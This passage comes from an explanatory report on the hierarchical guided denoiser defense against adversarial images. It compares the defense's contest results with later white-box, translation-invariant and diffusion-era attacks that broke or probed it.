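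The ten-point lead came mostly from results against FGSM. Against FGSM from Inception v4, the logit-guided denoiser scored 74.0% and the ensemble-trained model 57.3%, but against the iterative attack they scored 70.4% and 66.6%. In a harder test, Liao and colleagues attacked five networks at once. The denoiser scored 70.5% against FGSM, compared with 50.2% for the ensemble-trained model, but the two were nearly tied against an eight-step iterative attack, at 59.4% and 59.3%. Liao and colleagues describe this test as another win by a large margin, but the margin was large only against FGSM. The iterative result is the better guide to the contest, where the leading attacks were mostly iterative and used several source models. Even that result may overstate the denoiser's relative strength, because one of the five source networks had itself undergone ensemble adversarial training, which favours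 attacks on the ensemble-trained model.

The denoiser depended less than one might expect on the classifier and pictures used to train it. Liao and colleagues placed the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet. With ε at 16/255, it raised the ResNet's accuracy against black-box attacks from 48.6% to 72.7%, nearly as high as the 74.6% from a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. It lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.1 points, compared with 0.1 for the ResNet's own denoiser. Some of the training attacks had been computed on a ResNet, so this was not a test on an entirely unfamiliar kind of network.

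In another test, they trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Black-box accuracy rose from 41.7% to 72.2%, as large a gain as in the main experiment. The denoiser had evidently learned something general about perturbations, though the classifier used to train it had been trained on all 1,000 classes.

Later researchers built on both the denoiser's loss and its transfer between classifiers. *Denoised Smoothing*, a 2020 paper on defenses with provable guarantees, trained denoisers to remove random noise, using either a pixel loss or a loss based on the classifier's output. When the real classifier's gradients were unavailable, it used substitute classifiers to guide the training.

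### An "anti-adversarial transformer"

HGD's cleaned pictures often contain more pixel noise than the adversarial pictures it receives. Liao and colleagues plotted the change that each denoiser subtracted against the perturbation that the attack had added, and fitted a line. A perfect denoiser would give a slope of 1 with no scatter. The pixel-guided denoiser had a slope of 0.48, so it removed only about half of the perturbation. The logit-guided denoiser had a slope of 1.05, with a lot of scatter around the line.

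They concluded that HGD cancels the adversarial pattern, as the slope shows, and also makes other changes that make the image easier to classify correctly, so they call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

Liao and colleagues ran a test that partly separates these effects. They doubled the pixel-guided denoiser's correction, which brought its slope close to 1. On attacks made for Inception v3 with ε at 16/255, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, even though this also doubled the denoiser's own mistakes. Much of the pixel-guided denoiser's failure therefore came from removing too little of the perturbation. But the logit-guided denoiser still did better, at 69.2%, and the doubled correction lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 73.7%. Some of HGD's advantage must therefore come from what it adds to the picture, or from a better choice of what to remove.

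### The contest entry

The contest entry combined four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser. The classifiers were a ResNet-152, a ResNeXt-101, an Inception v3 and an Inception-ResNet v2. The two Inception models had undergone ensemble adversarial training, and the Inception-ResNet v2 was the baseline released by the organisers. The entry averaged the four sets of logits and chose the class with the highest average.

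In the team's own tests, this kind of pairing worked better than either classifier alone. An ordinary Inception v3 and an ensemble-trained one, each behind its own logit-guided denoiser, scored 72.2% and 73.8% on black-box attacks with ε at 16/255. Averaging their logits gave 75.7%. When both classifiers received the same denoised image, the score was only 72.7%, so using separate denoisers seems to have helped. The entry's average score of 95.3% therefore reflects ensemble adversarial training and averaging as well as denoising.

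Running eight networks did not slow the entry much. Its median time of 51 seconds per batch was well below the 87 to 129 seconds that Kurakin and colleagues report for the other top-five defenses.

Published accounts differ on the size of the training set. Kurakin and colleagues report 20,000 pictures, but the main experiment in the team's paper used 30,000. The difference arises because Liao and colleagues used 15,000 pictures for training and 5,000 for validation in their competition entry, according to the paper's supplement. They made 14 versions of each training picture, again making 210,000 in total.

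The paper counts these versions as 14 kinds of attack, all with ε at 16/255, but one is the unaltered picture and another only adds random noise. The other twelve are FGSM and iterative attacks, most of them against seven or eight source models at once. Some of the iterative attacks shrink their steps as they go. Others start with a quick attack and run a slower one only if some of the source models still classify the picture correctly.

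Those source models were also popular with attackers. TsAIL's own winning attack appears to have used the same eight networks, and Sangxia Huang's runner-up attack used at least four of them among its seven source models. TsAIL had not trained its defense on the other teams' attacks, but had trained it on perturbations computed from many of the same public models, which partly explains its success against "unknown" attacks.

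### What the tests left out

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that HGD's effectiveness depends on how well its training attacks represent the ones it will face. They trained it only on FGSM and iterative attacks, and they suggest adding perturbations produced by a trained network, the kind of attack that team iwiwi entered in the contest. The HGD entry's worst-case score of 11.8% shows that it could not handle at least one attack in the pool.

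Many newer cleaning defenses depend less on a list of known attacks because they use diffusion models, image generators that learn what ordinary pictures look like. *NADD* (2026), which proposes one such defense, describes combining a diffusion model with a classifier as the state of the art on robustness benchmarks, but impractically slow in its existing forms.

A more serious gap is that the attacks Liao and colleagues call "white-box" took no account of the denoiser. The attacker had the weights of the bare classifier, Inception v3. Liao and colleagues claim robustness against these attacks, but concede in a footnote that such attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" under the definition in Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Carlini and Wagner had used this kind of attacker as a minimum test for programs that detect adversarial examples, and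 thought any defense should pass it trivially.

The tests were even easier because both of their attacks had also been used in training, so only the photographs were new. The attacks computed on Inception v4 were also oblivious, since they ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues reasonably concentrated on black-box attacks, which they considered more likely in practice. But an attacker without the weights can still guess that there is a denoiser and train a similar one.

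*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists white-box robustness among HGD's advantages without mentioning the footnote. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% by attacking the denoiser and classifier together.

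In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) trace part of this weakness to the training data. HGD's training attacks target fixed classifiers and do not change as the denoiser does, so the denoiser never trains on perturbations aimed at itself. When Zhou and colleagues retrained HGD on CIFAR-10 with attacks computed through the denoiser and classifier together, it withstood white-box attacks significantly better but remained vulnerable. They concluded that the denoiser also needed a different loss.

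## Do these defenses hold against attackers who expect them?

HGD fails completely against an attacker who has its weights and accounts for the denoiser. Random resizing, which earned team iyswim second place, does almost as badly. Attackers without the weights were less successful in 2017, but later ones fooled both defenses on most images using only adversarial examples transferred from other models.

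### Attacking the denoiser and classifier together

In TsAIL's own tests, the attacks followed the gradient of the bare classifier and ignored the denoiser. An attacker who has both networks can treat them as one. Write D for the denoiser and f for the classifier. Both are differentiable, so the combined network f(D(x)) has a gradient too, and the chain rule gives it:

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = \left(\frac{\partial D(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D(x).$$

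The right-hand factor is the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture. The matrix in front of it describes how each value in the cleaned picture changes with each value in the input. An attack on the bare classifier leaves this matrix out. Standard software computes the product in one backward pass, so PGD needs no modification to run on the combined network.

A toy example, invented for this report, shows how much the missing matrix can matter. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1. The classifier's score is 1 + a + b, and a negative score is an error. The denoiser replaces each change with a − b, so the defended score is 1 + 2(a − b).

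| Change (a, b) | Score without the denoiser | Score with the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1, an error | 1, correct |
| (−1, 1) | 1, correct | −3, an error |

The bare classifier's gradient is (1, 1), so an attacker who follows it lowers both pixels, and the denoiser cancels that change perfectly. The gradient through the denoiser and classifier together is (2, −2), so an attacker who follows it lowers the first pixel and raises the second. The defended classifier is easier to fool, because changes of just over 0.25 per pixel are enough, whereas the bare classifier requires just over 0.5. Testing only the change (−1, −1) would have made the denoiser look completely successful.

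The same thing happened on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) measured 75% accuracy for HGD at ε = 2/255 when the attack ignored the denoiser. When they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and Carlini also got 0% at ε = 4/255, the smallest limit used in the contest. Their targeted attacks succeeded every time, so the attacker could choose which wrong label the classifier gave.

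Both papers describe HGD as one denoiser in front of one classifier, so the teams probably tested a single released model rather than the four-model contest entry, although neither team specifies this. The contest entry averages its models' logits, which is also differentiable, so the same attack would work on it in principle. Its accuracy might fall by a different amount, though, because two of its classifiers had undergone ensemble adversarial training.

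Random resizing poses a different problem for the attacker, because the network's input changes from one run to the next. Its designers had tested it with an attack that averaged over 21 fixed combinations of size and position. Uesato and colleagues measured 36% accuracy under that attack, with ε at 2/255. They then drew a new random combination r at every gradient step, which makes the attack maximise the average loss over all combinations:

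$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{r} \left[ J\big(f(r(x^{adv})), y\big) \right].$$

In tests by Uesato and colleagues, accuracy fell to under 1%. They studied each defensive idea separately, so this figure is probably for resizing alone, without the adversarially trained classifier that iyswim applied after it.

One defense in their study held up. A CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD examples had 47% accuracy under PGD with ε at 8/255. Uesato and colleagues did not suspect that its gradients were misleading, but they checked by attacking it with a gradient-free method that estimates the best direction from small random changes. Accuracy under that attack was 51%, and only 0.2% of pictures were misclassified under it but not under PGD. Stronger attacks do not defeat every defense, which makes HGD's fall to zero more informative.

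### Which attacker should a defense face?

Researchers disagree about how much these results count against a defense designed for transferred attacks. Liao and colleagues considered white-box attacks less likely in practical systems, so they prioritized black-box robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues call the white-box assumption "unrealistic". A company can keep its weights secret, return only the predicted label, and limit or monitor queries. They argue that a defense should focus on attacks that those measures cannot stop, because training for white-box robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures too much.

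HGD's white-box claim relied on oblivious attacks, and Athalye and Carlini objected to this. They wrote that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know that the target uses a denoiser and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box attacks.

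Uesato and colleagues took a position between these two, crediting HGD and ensemble adversarial training with real progress against black-box attacks but considering much of the reported progress on white-box robustness illusory. They also warned that a transfer test can give almost any result, depending on how closely the source model resembles the target. They defined a model's *obscurity* to an attack as the gap between the worst loss an allowed perturbation can cause and the loss the attack achieves. Gradient masking is one cause of obscurity.

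Part of this dispute comes from confusing knowing the weights with knowing that there is a denoiser. Liao and colleagues' argument about practical systems justifies withholding the weights in a test, but not assuming that the attacker has never thought of denoising. Sitawarin and colleagues made this distinction in their own evaluation, where the attacker knew the defender's strategy but not PubDef's weights.

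TsAIL published HGD's code and trained models, so anyone who deploys those exact models gives every attacker white-box access. The black-box argument applies only to defenders who train a private version, and the best evidence about that case comes from transfer attacks designed to get past defenses.

### The translation-invariant attack

Three members of the winning team helped develop such an attack. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed that defended models rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary models do. A perturbation fitted closely to the regions an ordinary source model uses can therefore miss the regions a defended target uses.

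Their remedy was to look for a perturbation that still works when the picture shifts slightly:

$$\max_{\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big).$$

Here T_{ij} moves the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weights w_{ij} shrink as the shifts grow. With shifts of up to seven pixels either way, the sum covers 15 × 15 = 225 pictures, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But image networks respond almost identically to slightly shifted copies of a picture. Dong and colleagues therefore computed one gradient, for the unshifted picture, and averaged shifted copies of it. This is the same as blurring the gradient with a kernel W, a small grid that holds the weights:

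$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big),$$

where the asterisk stands for convolution, the operation that replaces each value by a weighted average of its neighbours. The blur costs almost nothing to compute and can be added to any gradient attack.

The strongest version also randomly resized and padded the picture while computing gradients, as iyswim's defense does with its input. The table shows the share of pictures each defense misclassified when the attacks used four undefended source models, with ε at 16/255.

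| Defense | Momentum attack | Momentum with blur | Random resizing with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 38.6% | 73.3% | 82.6% |
| Random resizing (iyswim) | 32.8% | 68.3% | 81.4% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen networks | 50.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen networks | 48.3% | 74.4% | 82.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 32.8% | 69.6% | 78.0% |

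The strongest attack succeeded 82% of the time on average across all eight defenses. HGD had made the fewest errors against plain FGSM, on only 4.9% of pictures, but it had no such lead against this attack. Iyswim's entry did no better than the Inception-ResNet v2 it was built on. Resizing had raised that model's average score by 15 points in the contest, so the benefit seems to have depended on attackers not preparing for it.

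These figures and HGD's contest score of 95.3% come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure a loss of robustness. The contest score averaged many attacks, including many weak and targeted ones, over several values of ε. Dong and colleagues ran one strong attack at the largest ε on the organisers' 1,000 published development pictures. Unlike contest attackers, they could also test different kernel sizes against the defenses, including HGD and random resizing, before choosing one.

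HGD's worst-case score is a closer comparison. One contest attack had already reduced its accuracy to 11.8%, an error rate of 88.2%, so the 82.6% error rate was not its worst result. The clearest evidence of progress comes from comparing attacks within the table, where the pictures, source models and ε stay the same. Adding the blur to the momentum attack nearly doubled HGD's error rate.

### The 2018 rerun

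The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) repeated the contest in 2018 with nearly the same rules. Entrants could study and reuse the 2017 teams' published code. The organisers fixed ε at 32/255, double the old maximum. They also allowed 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, so attacks had to run almost five times faster than in 2017, though on a better processor.

*CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes the attacks that won both attack tracks. Before submitting them, the team ran its own unofficial tests against the four-model HGD entry and iyswim's defense, using the 1,000 development pictures.

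| Attack | Error rate, HGD | Error rate, random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| FGSM from Inception v3 | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| TsAIL's 2017 attack, cut to seven steps | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Winning non-targeted attack of 2018 | 100% | 99.9% |

For the winning attack, Sharma and colleagues took a trained attack network, apparently team iwiwi's from the 2017 contest, and doubled its perturbations. All the slow optimisation had happened during training, so the time limit hardly mattered. Liao and colleagues had themselves suggested adding this kind of perturbation to HGD's training data, and the result suggests they were right to worry about its absence.

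The test was harder for HGD than the original contest in two ways. TsAIL had trained HGD on perturbations of at most 16/255, and the test used perturbations twice as large. Two of HGD's four classifiers were also source models for both the seven-step attack and the winning attack, so the attackers had some of HGD's weights.

The targeted results are perhaps more striking, because targeted attacks had transferred poorly in 2017. TsAIL's winning targeted attack never made HGD output the assigned label, even when Sharma and colleagues extended it to 1,000 steps. Blurring the gradient with a Gaussian filter raised the success rate to 62.9% in ten steps. Sharma and colleagues said they did not understand why this worked so well. Dong and colleagues explained essentially the same method the following year.

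Knowing the attack helped the defenders too. The 2018 winning attack tended to make classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", whatever they showed. Sharma and colleagues, who also entered the defense track, set their own classifier to output its second-ranked label whenever the first was "jigsaw puzzle". This rule raised its accuracy against the attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, but it still misclassified most of the images.

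### Attacks and denoisers since 2025

HGD remains a common test for new transfer attacks, and the best of them now need only one undefended source model. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues computed attacks on a ResNet-50. One of these, called OPS, combines random image transformations with random perturbations while it gathers gradients. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used Inception v3 as the source. Their attack, FRO, stretches and shrinks parts of the picture and then tilts the whole picture as if seen from an angle. (This is the current version of the block-stretching paper whose attack broke the ensemble-trained models.)

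The table gives error rates with ε at 16/255. DiffPure is a newer cleaning defense that adds random noise to a picture and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

| Defense | Momentum, from ResNet-50 | OPS, from ResNet-50 | FRO, from Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 17.9% | 98.1% | 92.3% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 88.9% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 60.9% | 43.0% |

HGD looks much better than adversarial training against the momentum attack but much worse against OPS. The adversarially trained model misclassifies about 40% of images even under weak attacks, but stronger attacks raise its error rate comparatively little. Someone who tested these defenses only with the best attack from the 2017 contest would probably choose the wrong one.

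DiffPure's results vary widely between studies. OPS fooled it on 31.6% of pictures when Liu and colleagues ran the attack with Inception v3 as the source model, compared with 88.9% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which used a different source model. Liu and colleagues also limited every attack to 21 transformed copies of the picture per step, so their figure may be lower partly because the attack used less computation.

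Success rates also depend on the attack in other recent tests. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), a plain translation-invariant attack from Inception v3 alone fools HGD on 16.9% of pictures and random resizing on 12.0%. The attack proposed in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) has an average success rate of 59.8% against seven defenses, including these two.

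Diffusion-based denoisers seem to resist direct attacks better than HGD did. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that DiffPure kept 40.6% accuracy on ImageNet at its lowest noise setting and 48.2% at a middle one under PGD with ε at 4/255, the limit at which HGD had fallen to 0%. More noise masks more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. At the highest setting, accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped from about 73% to 61.7%, and accuracy under attack fell back to 41.7%.

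These figures may still be too high, because diffusion models are difficult to attack properly. They clean a picture in many random steps, so computing useful gradients takes a lot of processing. DiffPure's developers originally reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later evaluation that put it at 45.83%. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion-based denoiser left accuracy at 69% because it failed to produce useful gradients. A 100-step PGD attack then reduced accuracy to about 20%, but it took two days on two high-end processors. Few evaluations use that much computation, so a high score for one of these denoisers may reflect the difficulty of attacking it as well as its robustness.
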